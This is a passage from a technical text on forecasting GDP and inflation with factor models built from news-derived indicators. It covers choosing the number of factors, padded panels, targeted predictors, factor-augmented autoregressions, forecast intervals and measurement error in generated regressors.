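$$IC_{p2}(k) = \ln V(k) + k\,\frac{N+T}{NT}\,\ln\bigl(\min(N,T)\bigr)$$

and the researcher picks the $k$ that makes it smallest. For 200 indicators and 300 months, the penalty is 0.044 per factor. A further factor must therefore remove at least 4.3% of the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. The table applies this to a made-up panel.

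| Factors | Unexplained variance | Log of unexplained variance | Penalty | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 70% | −0.357 | 0.044 | −0.313 |
| 2 | 62% | −0.478 | 0.088 | −0.390 |
| 3 | 58% | −0.545 | 0.132 | −0.412 |
| 4 | 56% | −0.580 | 0.177 | −0.403 |

The criterion selects three factors. In Bai and Ng's simulations, it was precise when the panel had at least 40 series and 40 periods. With 10 series and 100 periods, however, it chose eight factors, the maximum allowed, even when there was only one. The criterion is therefore unreliable for a panel as small as Burri's, which has fourteen Swiss series.

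Near-copies of an indicator can also inflate the estimated number of factors. Suppose that the panel of 200 includes a dozen versions of one indicator, and that half of that indicator's variance is unrelated to the rest of the panel. The movement that only these versions share then makes up 12 × 0.5/200 = 3% of the panel's total variance. Once three factors have reduced the unexplained variance to 58%, that 3% is enough to be counted as a fourth factor.

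The number of factors in the panel may also differ from the number needed for a forecast. Boivin and Ng point out that if the target depends on the panel's third factor, the forecaster has to extract at least three. In their simulations, using too few factors made forecasts noticeably worse, while using one too many made little difference. Forecasters are therefore safer extracting a few more factors than the criterion indicates and using the forecasting regression to choose among them.

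### When more indicators make the factor worse

Suppose that the three-series panel gains a fourth column, which is an exact copy of the jobs series. In a principal component, each weight is proportional to the covariance between its series and the component. If $w$ is the weight on each copy and $v$ the weight on banks and on exports, then

$$2w + v = \mu w, \qquad w + 1.5v = \mu v$$

where $\mu$ is the component's variance when the squared weights sum to one. The larger solution is $\mu$ = 2.78, with $v$ = 0.78$w$. News about jobs had 33% of the total weight before and now has 2/(2 + 2 × 0.78) = 56%.

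This month's factor stays at −1.35 because the jobs reading is close to the average of the three. The two panels give different factors when the series diverge. If the tone of news about jobs falls to −1.5 while the other two stay at zero, the factor is −0.61 in the original panel and −1.00 in the padded one. With ten identical jobs series in place of one, jobs would have 90% of the weight.

The usual measure of fit, the share of the panel's variance explained by the first component, rises from 67% to 70%, even though the panel contains no new information and the factor estimate has become worse. If a single factor drives all three original series and their noise is unrelated, the squared correlation between the estimated factor and the true one falls from 0.75 to 0.71. A fourth series with noise of its own would have raised it to 0.80.

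Boivin and Ng explained how adding more series to a panel can do harm. Researchers tend to begin with the best series in each category, such as total industrial production, and then add narrower or noisier ones from the same categories. The factors explain less of the variation in each added series, and its errors are more likely to be correlated with those of series already in the panel. Even uncorrelated noise can do harm if there is enough of it. For example, doubling the number of series in a simple average makes the average less precise if the new series have more than three times the noise variance of the old ones.

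Extra series can also push a useful factor down the ranking of components. In one simulation, Boivin and Ng forecast a target that depended on a factor behind 20 series. One component extracted from those 20 gave an error of 0.28, on a scale where a useless factor scores about 1. They then added 20 series that responded more strongly to a different factor. The first component now followed that factor instead, and the error rose to 1.07. Extracting two components reduced the error to 0.30.

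Boivin and Ng also examined the question using 147 monthly US series. After they removed six factors, 115 of the series still had an idiosyncratic component that correlated above 0.5 with another series' component. For two stock price indexes, the correlation was 0.99. They forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes twelve months ahead, from 1971 to 1997. The table shows the average forecast errors relative to an autoregression with four lags. Some rules begin by extracting either six or three factors to measure the noise, so the table gives both versions.

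| Series used to extract the factors | Number | Real activity, six / three factors | Prices, six / three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Without the closest matches | 71 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Without the two closest matches | 33 | 0.72 / 0.94 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Same rule, updated at each forecast date | 33 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
| All, with less weight on noisy series | 147 | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.90 / 0.86 |
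| All, with less weight on series with shared noise | 147 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Prices, money, interest and exchange rates only | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |

Boivin and Ng concluded that factors from as few as 40 pre-screened series often did as well as factors from all 147, or better. The table supports "as well" more firmly than "better". The best result for 33 series depends on using data from the whole period to choose them, and it disappears when the first step uses three factors instead of six. When the selection was updated at each date, 33 series roughly matched the full panel for real activity and did slightly worse for prices. More than 100 of the series therefore added very little.

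A text panel is much easier to pad than a panel of official statistics. A researcher can score "inflation", "prices" and "cost of living" with windows of five, ten and fifteen words in four newspapers, and obtain 36 columns that all measure the tone of news about inflation. The number of distinct subjects is therefore a better guide to the effective size of a text panel than the number of columns. The choice of newspaper can also overrepresent a subject. A panel from a financial daily will contain many series about markets, so its first factor may be mainly a market factor.

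### Remedies that ignore the target

The simplest remedy is to prune the panel. The researcher extracts factors, looks for pairs of indicators whose idiosyncratic components are highly correlated, and keeps the one that the factors explain better. Pruning doesn't use GDP data, so it cannot overfit the target. As the table shows, however, its results can depend heavily on the number of factors extracted in the first step. It also discards information if the copies are imperfect. For text, it often makes more sense to average the near-copies into one column before extracting factors. The 36 inflation series would then count once, but the average would keep what each newspaper adds.

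A related approach is to sort the indicators into groups and extract a factor from each. Boivin and Ng took one factor each from real series, nominal series and volatile series such as stock prices and orders. The errors for real activity fell from 0.76 to 0.68, but those for prices rose from 0.81 to 0.85. Grouping suits text indicators because the subject of each indicator is usually known in advance. It also keeps a subject with many indicators from dominating the factors, though the researcher can still choose the wrong groups.

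Weighting keeps every indicator but gives some less influence. One of Boivin and Ng's rules divides by the variance of each indicator's idiosyncratic component, and it produced large gains for real activity. It can backfire when the factor already mostly reflects a group of near-copies. In the padded example, the factor leaves 14% of the variance of each jobs series unexplained and 47% of the variance of the other two, so the rule would weight the copies' errors three and a half times as heavily as those of the other two. Another rule divides by the average size of an indicator's noise covariances with the whole panel, which penalises shared noise directly. It beat equal weighting for about 65% of the 147 series and is the better choice for text, provided that the copies don't dominate the factor from the start.

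Dynamic factor models address timing. They let an indicator respond to past values of the factor and describe how the factor itself evolves:

$$x_{it} = \lambda_{i0} f_t + \lambda_{i1} f_{t-1} + u_{it}, \qquad f_t = \gamma f_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

where $u_{it}$ and $\eta_t$ are noise and surprises. This suits news in which subjects turn at different times, as they did in the Dutch newspaper in 2008. The equation for $f_t$ also helps to estimate the factor when some of the latest data are missing. However, the model has more parameters, and text series with little autocorrelation may offer few dynamics to exploit. Ordinary principal components can already handle short delays, because Stock and Watson show that $f_t$ and $f_{t-1}$ can enter the standard model as two separate factors. Near-copies remain a problem in either version.

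### Letting the target choose the indicators

None of these methods uses the target, so they can all miss a small source of variation in the panel that matters for GDP. *Targeted empirical Bayes for more supervised joint factor analysis* (2025) cites an extreme dataset published by Hadi and Ling in 1998. All the components except the last together explained 99.96% of the variance in the predictors, but only the last was related to the outcome.

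Bai and Ng (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, a paper that they published in a journal two years later, screened the indicators before extracting factors. The basic version has three steps:

1. For each indicator, regress the target on the indicator's earlier values, together with a constant and four lags of the target.
2. Keep the indicators whose t-statistic exceeds a threshold, such as 1.65 in absolute value.
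3. Extract principal components from the indicators that remain.

The regression needs lags of the target because an indicator that only repeats the information in past inflation doesn't help an autoregression. But the procedure tests indicators one at a time, so it can select many that are nearly the same. If one version of jobs tone passes, its eleven near-copies probably will too.

Bai and Ng therefore also used least angle regression, which ranks the indicators jointly. It starts with the indicator most correlated with the target, then adds those that best explain the remaining variation in the target. Once it has selected a jobs series, similar series explain little more and rank lower. Bai and Ng extracted factors from the 30 highest-ranked of 132 US series, in some cases after adding squared values to the list.

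For inflation between 1970 and 2003, at least one targeted or nonlinear variant beat ordinary factors in every comparison. This evidence is limited because the comparisons included about a dozen variants and the best one varied. For one-month forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, most methods were less accurate than the autoregression. Results elsewhere are mixed. Fosten (2017), in *Revisiting Targeted Factors*, cites studies in which targeting improved forecasts of German and New Zealand GDP, and one in which it did not improve forecasts of Dutch GDP and inflation.

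Fosten suspected that screening sometimes fails because it keeps indicators that predict the target but are very noisy. Fosten's solution multiplies each indicator's screening weight by a noise weight, so an indicator must survive the screening and then counts for less if its idiosyncratic component is large. In Fosten's tests on US series, the combined methods had smaller errors than screening or noise weighting alone.

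Selection can also be unstable. Bai and Ng found that interest rates were among the best predictors of inflation one month ahead but ranked below fiftieth at twelve months, and that the chosen set changed with the sample period. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, report the same weakness for the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. When predictors move together, a few new observations can change which one is selected, so a list of "the words that predict GDP" deserves little trust, even when it forecasts accurately.

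### Partial least squares and the three-pass filter

Partial least squares keeps every indicator and weights each one, once standardised, by its covariance with the target. If the jobs, banks and exports series have correlations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 with next quarter's growth, exports get two thirds of the weight and the other two get a sixth each.

The three-pass regression filter, which Kelly and Pruitt introduced in 2015, reaches a very similar result through ordinary regressions:

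1. For each indicator, regress its history on the target's later values and keep the slope.
2. For each period, regress that period's readings of all the indicators on their slopes. The coefficient is the factor's value in that period.
3. Regress the target on this factor.

Both methods can find a relevant factor even if it explains little of the panel, and they often need only one factor where principal components need several. Neither adjusts for near-copies, which all receive the same weight. Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, included the filter, targeted factors and dynamic factors in a large comparison on US data. A weighted average of all the forecasts and an average of many small regressions did best for industrial production and employment. For inflation, the methods that used many series did worse than an autoregression.

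The greater danger is overfitting. Suppose that all N indicators are independent noise, unrelated to the target. In large samples, the first partial least squares factor nevertheless explains a share of about

$$\frac{N}{N+T}$$

of the target's variance in the estimation sample. With 200 indicators and 100 quarters, this is 67%. With 2,000 indicators it is 95%. A principal component from the same panel would explain about 1%, because its weights don't depend on the target. Real text indicators move together, so they overfit less than independent noise, but the excellent fit of a targeted factor still says almost nothing about its forecasts.

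Screening has a milder form of the same problem. A threshold of 1.65 admits about 10% of unrelated indicators, or 20 out of 200, all of which happened to move with GDP in the past. The forecaster must therefore repeat the selection at every date in the out-of-sample test.

### Factors too weak to find

The case for using the target is strongest when a factor affects only a small part of a large panel. Hounyo and Li (2026), in *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak*, give the example of the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which moves only a few series but is among the most reliable predictors of recessions. Principal component analysis ranks factors by how much variance they explain, so it ranks such a factor low or fails to separate it from noise.

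How weak is too weak? Suppose that a factor moves $m$ of the N indicators, that noise is independent and equally large in all of them, and that the factor's variance in each affected indicator is a quarter of the noise variance. Let $s = m/4$. A standard result for large panels gives the squared correlation between the estimated factor and the true one as

$$\frac{s^2 - N/T}{s(s+1)}$$

if $s^2$ exceeds $N/T$, and zero otherwise. The table compares a panel of 2,000 indicators over 300 months with a panel that contains only the affected ones.

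| Indicators that the factor moves | Squared correlation, all 2,000 indicators | Squared correlation, affected indicators only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

When the factor affects only ten of the 2,000 indicators, the estimate from the full panel is unrelated to it, though those ten alone would have measured it quite well. A factor that affects 50 indicators is strong enough that selection makes little difference. *Does Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Sparse Weak Factor Models?* (2023) likewise shows that principal components can estimate some factors with many zero loadings and recover which loadings are zero.

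Giglio, Xiu and Zhang, in *Prediction When Factors are Weak*, look for weak factors in rounds. They select the indicators most correlated with the target, extract one component from them, remove its influence from the data and repeat. Another method, scaled principal components, multiplies each indicator by its slope in a regression of the target on that indicator. This shrinks irrelevant indicators but never removes them, so in a very large panel their noise can still add up. Hounyo and Li combine the two, scaling first and then selecting. With more than 1,500 monthly predictors, their method forecast eight quarterly US targets more accurately than the other factor methods, at horizons from one quarter to two years. The useful predictors changed sharply during the pandemic, and a selection based on past data is most likely to fail at such times. Hounyo and Li acknowledge that no method can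 reliably recover a factor that is weak enough.

Weak factors are a smaller concern for the forecaster of 17 December, who has 200 indicators and 300 months of news. A factor behind just ten of the 200 would have a squared correlation of 0.64 with its estimate from the full panel, and 0.71 with its estimate from those ten alone. Selecting indicators could therefore raise the squared correlation by at most 0.07, and would risk overfitting. It is better to merge the near-copies first, then extract three or four ordinary components, and use targeted factors only as a benchmark for them.

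## Estimating a factor-augmented autoregression

Once the forecaster has extracted a few factors, they are columns of numbers like any other predictor, and the remaining work is ordinary regression. Most applied work follows an equation from Stock and Watson's *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002):

$$y^{h}_{t+h} = \alpha_h + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\beta_{hj}'\hat F_{t-j+1} + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\gamma_{hj}\,y_{t-j+1} + \varepsilon^{h}_{t+h}$$

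Here $\hat F_t$ contains the $k$ estimated factors and $y_t$ is the target's growth in the latest period. The equation uses the latest $m$ values of each factor and the latest $p$ values of growth. The subscript $h$ means each horizon has its own coefficients.

The left-hand side is average growth over the next $h$ periods. For monthly industrial production (IP), it is $(1200/h)\ln(IP_{t+h}/IP_t)$, the average annualised growth rate in per cent. A forecaster interested in a single quarter can use that quarter's growth instead. For prices, Stock and Watson predicted how far average inflation over the next $h$ months would differ from inflation in the latest month.

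The estimation has two steps:

1. Extract the factors from the whole panel, up to the latest period $T$.
2. Regress the target on the factors and its own past, using every period whose outcome is already known. Then put the latest factors and growth rates into the fitted equation.

The last row of the regression pairs the predictors of period $T-h$ with the outcome in period $T$. With 100 quarters of data and a four-quarter horizon, the regression has at most 96 rows. In a separate theoretical paper, Stock and Watson prove that the resulting forecast converges to the forecast based on the true factors and coefficients as the numbers of indicators and periods both grow.

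### A forecast with and without the factor

Suppose that the fitted equation for next quarter's growth, in per cent per quarter and not annualised, is

$$\text{growth} = 0.20 + 0.30 \times \text{last growth} + 0.25 \times \text{factor}.$$

Growth was 0.4% last quarter, and the factor is −1.35, the gloomy reading from the three-series example. The forecast is 0.20 + 0.12 − 0.34 = −0.02%, or roughly no growth. An autoregression fitted to the same quarters might be 0.19 + 0.35 × last quarter's growth, which gives 0.33%.

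Nearly all of the gap comes from the factor. The autoregression also has a larger coefficient on last quarter's growth (0.35 instead of 0.30). News tends to be gloomy when growth is low, so the coefficient on past growth picks up part of the omitted factor's effect.

### Direct and iterated forecasts

The equation above produces direct forecasts, because the forecaster fits a separate regression for each horizon. The forecaster could instead fit a one-quarter equation and iterate it, feeding each forecast back in as if it were data. Iterating also requires an equation to forecast the factor, since next quarter's news is unknown too.

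Suppose that the factor is expected to halve each quarter. Putting the one-quarter forecasts back into the example gives growth two quarters ahead as

$$0.26 + 0.09 \times \text{last growth} + 0.20 \times \text{factor},$$

or 0.03%. A direct forecast estimates these three numbers freely, by regressing growth on the growth and the factor of two quarters earlier.

Iterating the one-quarter equations uses the data more efficiently than direct forecasting if the equations are correct, but if they are slightly wrong, the errors build up with each step. Stock and Watson preferred direct forecasts because a full model of the factors needs many coefficients. With four factors, one target and two lags of each, it would have 55.

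Leroux and colleagues found mixed results for US industrial production. Between 1970 and 2014, an iterated autoregression had a mean squared error up to 10% larger than a direct one. In a factor model that treats the target as one of the panel's series, the iterated version was more accurate up to six months ahead, but the direct version was clearly better at twelve months. Its mean squared error at that horizon was 0.69 times that of the direct autoregression, compared with 0.78 for the iterated version.

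Direct forecasts seem safer than iterated ones for text-derived factors. In an iterated forecast, a factor with little autocorrelation returns almost to zero after one or two steps, so the news drops out of the forecast. A direct regression can still capture an effect that takes several quarters to arrive.

### Choosing the lags

Stock and Watson let the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) choose the number of factors and lags. For a regression with $n$ observations and $q$ coefficients, it is

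$$BIC = \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{sum of squared residuals}}{n}\right) + q\,\frac{\ln n}{n}.$$

The forecaster fits every candidate equation and keeps the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Adding a coefficient lowers the BIC only if it removes at least 4.5% of the remaining variance with 100 observations, or 1.9% with 300.

Their most general version allowed one to four factors, one to three values of each factor and zero to six values of growth, which gives 84 candidates. It took the factors in order, so it could not use the third without the first two. Leroux and colleagues also tested a version that can skip factors, because it keeps only those with significant coefficients.

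The BIC can select too many lags when the data are monthly and the forecast horizon is long. Growth over the year from January and growth over the year from February share eleven months, so 300 monthly observations contain only about 25 non-overlapping years, but the BIC treats them as 300 independent observations. A forecaster with a short text archive should therefore set a low maximum number of lags before applying the BIC.

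### Which history to use

At each new forecast date, the forecaster adds the latest data and either keeps all earlier observations (an expanding window) or drops the oldest one (a rolling window). An expanding window gives more precise coefficient estimates, but a rolling window adapts faster if the relationship between news and growth changes.

Stock and Watson used an expanding window that began in 1959. Leroux and colleagues used a rolling window of about ten years and found that the best forecasting equations changed a great deal over time. Ten years of monthly data give more than 100 observations, but ten years of quarterly GDP give only 40. Under the formula of Belkin and colleagues, estimating two coefficients from 40 quarters adds about 5% to the error variance, compared with 2% for 100 quarters. An expanding window is usually the better default for quarterly targets.

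Whichever window they choose, forecasters should repeat every step at each forecast date. For their first forecast, made as of January 1970, Stock and Watson used only observations up to that month to screen for outliers, standardise the series, extract the factors, choose the lags and estimate the coefficients. At the twelve-month horizon, this left 109 rows for the regression. They then repeated all these steps for the February forecast.

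Each new extraction replaces the entire history of the factors. The forecaster can't append the latest value to last month's series, because the sign of a component may have flipped or two components may have switched order.

### Stock and Watson's experiment

Stock and Watson tested the model on eight monthly US series, four measuring real activity and four measuring prices, at horizons of 6, 12 and 24 months. The panel had 215 series, including output, employment, orders, interest rates and stock prices, but none derived from text. They compared the model's forecasts for 1970 to 1998 with those from a direct autoregression, a small vector autoregression (which forecasts three series jointly from their past values), a model with well-known leading indicators and, for inflation, an equation based on unemployment.

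The table shows mean squared errors at the twelve-month horizon, divided by those of the autoregression. The models in the one-factor and two-factor columns also include the target's own lags.

| Target | Leading indicators | One factor | Two factors | Factors and all lags chosen by BIC | Factors only, chosen by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
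| Personal income | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Consumer prices | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Consumer prices without food and energy | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 1.55 |
| Producer prices | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 2.40 |

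In several cases the factor forecasts had mean squared errors a third below those of the benchmarks. For industrial production, the mean squared error of the version with lags was 0.57 times the autoregression's (a relative RMSE of 0.75) and about two thirds of the leading-indicator model's.

The first factor alone did not improve forecasts of real activity. It mostly tracked output and employment, and the target's own lags already contain that information. Adding the second factor, which tracked interest rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation, did improve the forecasts. A text panel could easily behave the same way, with a first factor that measures the current state of the economy and a later one that helps predict its future.

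Inflation forecasts needed only one factor, but without past inflation they were much worse than the autoregression's. For real activity, two factors with no factor lags did about as well as the BIC's choices, though a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to use two.

The factor model's gains over the autoregression grew with the horizon. At 24 months, the factor model with lags reduced the squared error by 18% to 43% for the four real series, while the leading-indicator model did worse than the autoregression on all four. At six months, the leading-indicator model forecast employment better: its squared error relative to the autoregression was 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the factor model.

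These ratios are imprecise. The 0.57 has a standard error of 0.27, so the data do not rule out a true ratio of one. When Stock and Watson estimated the best combination of the factor forecast and the autoregressive forecast, the factor forecast received a weight of 0.76, with a standard error of 0.13. That is stronger evidence that the factors contained useful information. However, all the tests used data as revised by May 1999, which no forecaster had at the time.

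### The same model as a benchmark today

Researchers now use factor models mainly as benchmarks for new methods. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) uses a linear dynamic factor model as its benchmark for US data because policy institutions rely on such models. In *Factor-Driven Network Informed Restricted Vector Autoregression* (2025), the baseline model forecasts monthly US industrial production with eight factors and a rolling window of 480 months. Modelling the links between the series' idiosyncratic components reduced the forecast error only with the paper's new network method, while the lasso brought no improvement.

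Factors also serve as inputs to other methods. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) forecasts US inflation from eight components and their lags, together with four lags of about 128 individual series. With more than 500 predictors, the regressions must penalise large coefficients.

The most informative recent test is in *MACROCAST*, where Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) built a small neural network for macroeconomic forecasting. One of their benchmarks is a factor-augmented autoregression with direct forecasts, though they label it "DFM", for dynamic factor model. They ran it on 123 monthly US series from 1999 to 2024, using the data vintages available at each date and leaving out the first half of 2020.

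Its median relative RMSE against a one-lag autoregression was 0.977 for the current month and 0.979 for the next. At horizons of three months or more, the median was slightly above one. The ratio varied widely between targets. One month ahead, it was 0.87 for payroll employment but 1.58 for the federal funds rate, the main US policy interest rate. The neural network's median was 0.971 one month ahead and below one at every horizon.

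Carriero and colleagues obtained a relative RMSE of 1.02 for industrial production a year ahead, compared with Stock and Watson's 0.75. Part of the difference arises because Carriero and colleagues used unrevised data and forecast growth in a single month, which is noisier than average growth over a year. Still, a forecaster starting today should expect official data to bring gains in accuracy of only a few per cent, and none for many series.

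### Why the model can lose to the autoregression it contains

Estimated factors can make a forecast worse, and Boivin and Ng show how by splitting the difference between the model's error variance and the autoregression's:

$$\sigma^2_{\hat F} - \sigma^2_{AR} = \left(\sigma^2_{\hat F} - \sigma^2_{F}\right) + \left(\sigma^2_{F} - \sigma^2_{AR}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\hat F}$ is the error variance with estimated factors, $\sigma^2_F$ the variance with the true factors, and $\sigma^2_{AR}$ the variance of the autoregression. The first bracket is the error variance added by having to estimate the factors. The second is the change in error variance from adding the true factors to the autoregression, which in a large sample is zero or negative because their coefficients could always be set to zero.

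Suppose the autoregression has an error variance of 0.30, which would fall to 0.25 with the true factor and to 0.265 with the estimated one. Adding the estimated factor then changes the error variance by 0.015 − 0.05 = −0.035, where 0.015 is the increase from estimating the factor and 0.05 is the reduction the true factor would give. The factor model therefore forecasts better than the autoregression.

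In a short sample, estimating the coefficients also adds error. Suppose the true factor would reduce the variance only from 0.30 to 0.295. The next table adds the error from estimating one coefficient for the autoregression and two for the factor model, using the formula of Belkin and colleagues.

| Quarters in the regression | Autoregression | With the true factor |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.308 | 0.311 |
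| 100 | 0.303 | 0.301 |

With 40 quarters of data, the factor model is less accurate, even though its factor is real and free of noise. With 100 quarters it is more accurate, but only by 0.002, and it would not take much noise in the factor to erase that advantage.

Forecasts from estimated factors can be very close to those from the true factors or very far from them. Boivin and Ng simulated 12,150 combinations of panel size, noise and number of factors, and scored how closely the two sets of forecasts matched, with 1 for a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.99. Adding noisy series to the panel improved the match until there were about 22 of them, and after that made it worse.

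Changes in the economy can also weaken the relationship between news and growth after the estimation period. The model would still apply the old coefficient. In the worked example, a factor value of −1.35 would take 0.34 percentage points off the forecast even if the factor no longer predicted growth.

### How uncertain the forecast is

The forecast of −0.02% needs an interval around it. Bai and Ng (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, derive the variance of the forecast error:

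$$\operatorname{var}(\hat\varepsilon_{T+h}) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{T}\,\hat z_T'\operatorname{Avar}(\hat\delta)\,\hat z_T + \frac{1}{N}\,\hat\alpha'\operatorname{Avar}(\tilde F_T)\,\hat\alpha$$

The first term is the variance of the shock, the part of growth that could not have been forecast from the predictors. The second comes from estimating the coefficients $\hat\delta$ and is larger when the latest predictors $\hat z_T$ are far from their averages. The third comes from estimating the latest factors $\tilde F_T$ and is larger when their coefficients $\hat\alpha$ are large. "Avar" is the large-sample variance before division by $T$ or $N$.

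The worked example uses 100 quarters, a shock with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and 200 indicators that each contain as much noise as signal. The table compares the case where noise is uncorrelated across indicators with the case where it has a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, as it might if all the indicators came from a single news archive.

| | Unrelated noise | Noise correlation of 0.1 |
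|---|---|---|
| Variance from the shock | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Variance from the coefficients | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Variance from the factor | 0.0003 | 0.0065 |
| 95% interval for growth | −1.01 to 0.98 | −1.02 to 0.99 |
| 95% interval for expected growth | −0.19 to 0.15 | −0.25 to 0.21 |

The interval in the last row leaves out the shock, so it reflects only the uncertainty about average growth given the current state of the economy. The autoregression's forecast of 0.33% falls outside this interval but well inside the one for growth itself. A single quarter's outcome therefore can't show which of the two models is better.

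Bai and Ng also show when a forecaster can ignore the error from estimating the factors. The usual standard errors for the coefficients are valid if $\sqrt{T}/N$ is close to zero, and with $T = 100$ quarters and $N = 200$ indicators it is 0.05. The interval for expected growth needs a stricter condition. Its factor term is negligible relative to its coefficient term only if $T/N$ is close to zero, and in this example $T/N$ is 0.5.

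Both conditions assume that the noise is at most weakly correlated across indicators. With a correlation of 0.1 in every pair, the 200 text indicators are only as informative as about ten with uncorrelated noise, so $\sqrt{T}/N$ is effectively 1. In Bai and Ng's simulations, 95% intervals that ignored correlated noise contained the expected value only 63% to 89% of the time. Intervals for the outcome itself still contained it 93% to 95% of the time, because the shock accounts for most of their width.

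A correction that estimates the correlations from past data raised coverage of the expected value to 92% or 93% in panels of 200 series and at least 100 periods. With 50 series and 200 periods, coverage reached only 69% to 78%.

The intervals for growth also assume that shocks follow a normal distribution, which is hard to defend after 2020. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by simulating many alternative histories from the model's residuals and re-estimating the model on each. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for factor models* finds that the bootstrap is also more accurate when the panel has relatively few series. At horizons longer than one period, neighbouring forecast errors overlap, so they are correlated. Djogbenou, Gonçalves and Perron (2015), in *Bootstrap inference in regressions with estimated factors and serial correlation*, adapt the method to preserve that correlation.

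### Errors in the text indicators themselves

Bai and Ng's formula takes the indicators as given, but a text indicator is itself an estimate. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of using such estimates in a regression as if they were data.

Their simplest example is a count of articles about economic policy uncertainty. If $\theta$ is the true rate of such coverage and $C$ the number of articles in a period, the observed share differs from $\theta$ by chance. In a large sample, the estimated coefficient then tends to

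$$\gamma \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta) + E[1/C]\;E[\theta(1-\theta)]}$$

instead of the true $\gamma$. Suppose that the true share averages 2% and has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With 1,000 articles a quarter, the coefficient shrinks to 56% of its true value. With 10,000 articles, it is 93%.

The usual confidence intervals don't reveal the problem. Battaglia and colleagues show that when the measurement error is small but not negligible, the intervals have the right width but are centred on the wrong value. If a one-standard-deviation rise in the true share raises growth by 0.25 percentage points, the estimate based on 1,000 articles would be around 0.14. With 100 quarters, a typical 95% interval would run from 0.06 to 0.22 and miss the true value.

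Even very accurate classifiers can cause this bias. In one application, Battaglia and colleagues related wages to a language model's highly accurate labels for remote work in job advertisements, and most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

Battaglia and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to calculate the bias and remove it, which for classifiers requires a sample of texts with known labels. The second is to estimate the text model and the regression jointly. They argue that errors in sentiment indexes also limit forecasting models, and that their methods could improve these models.

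For forecasting, though, a shrunken coefficient is often preferable. The next reading of the indicator will be noisy too, and a smaller coefficient makes the forecast react less to that noise. Applying the corrected coefficient to the same noisy indicator would usually make the forecast worse. Joint estimation could help more, because it may also produce a better indicator.

The bias does hurt forecasts when the amount of noise changes. In an archive that grows from 3,000 articles a month to 17,000, the noisier early years pull the coefficient toward zero, and the model then reacts too little to the more precise recent readings. Misclassification also hurts forecasts when the error rates drift, but the regression adjusts automatically for constant rates. For example, if a classifier always misses 20% of recession articles and wrongly includes 5% of the others, the measured share is on average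 0.05 plus 0.75 times the true share, and the estimated intercept and slope account for that.

### Combining text with official data

A forecaster who also has official series can extract common factors from a single panel of all the indicators, or extract text factors and hard-data factors separately. In a single panel, the larger group tends to dominate the common factors. Suppose that 200 text indicators have correlations of 0.2 with one another, 100 official series have correlations of 0.3 with one another, and the correlation between any text indicator and any official series is 0.1. The text indicators then receive 67% of the total weight in the first component. With 2,000 text indicators they receive 97%, so the "common" factor reflects almost only news. Scaling down the text columns so that both groups have the same total variance limits this effect.

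Separate factors enter the regression side by side:

$$y^{h}_{t+h} = a + b\,y_t + c\,\hat F^{\text{hard}}_t + d\,\hat F^{\text{text}}_t + e_{t+h}$$

Neither group can crowd out the other, and the coefficient $d$ measures what the text factor contributes once the official data are in the equation. Estimating the additional coefficient raises the expected squared error by about 1% with 100 quarters of data. If the two factors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of each coefficient is almost three times as large as with uncorrelated factors. The forecast may still be good, but $d$ will be a poor measure of the text's value.

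The closest evidence comes from Boivin and Ng, who found that grouping the series before extracting factors improved forecasts of real activity but not of prices. Factors from the real series added little to forecasts of real activity, because the equation already contained four lags of the target. The useful information was in the nominal series, which the more numerous real series had pushed into the later components of the full panel. The same could happen to a few informative text indicators in a panel of mostly official data, or to a few informative official series in a panel of mostly text indicators.

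Separate factors are the better starting point for the forecaster working on 17 December, because each factor can extend as far as its own data allow. In a single panel, the software would fill in the missing official figures largely from the news, and the forecaster would struggle to tell how much of the latest factor reflected measured activity.

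## Estimating a bridge equation when data arrive at different frequencies

On 17 December, the text factor covers 77 of the fourth quarter's 92 days. The bridge equation uses the factor's average over the whole quarter, so the forecaster first extends the factor to 31 December with an auxiliary model, a small equation that forecasts the factor.

The standard reference for bridge equations is *Bridge models to forecast the euro area GDP* (Baffigi, Golinelli and Parigi, 2004), but the method is older. *MIDAS and bridge equations* (Schumacher, 2014) lists an application from 1996. The European Central Bank still uses bridge equations, and kept them at the centre of its short-term models in a recent overhaul described in *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025).

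### The two equations

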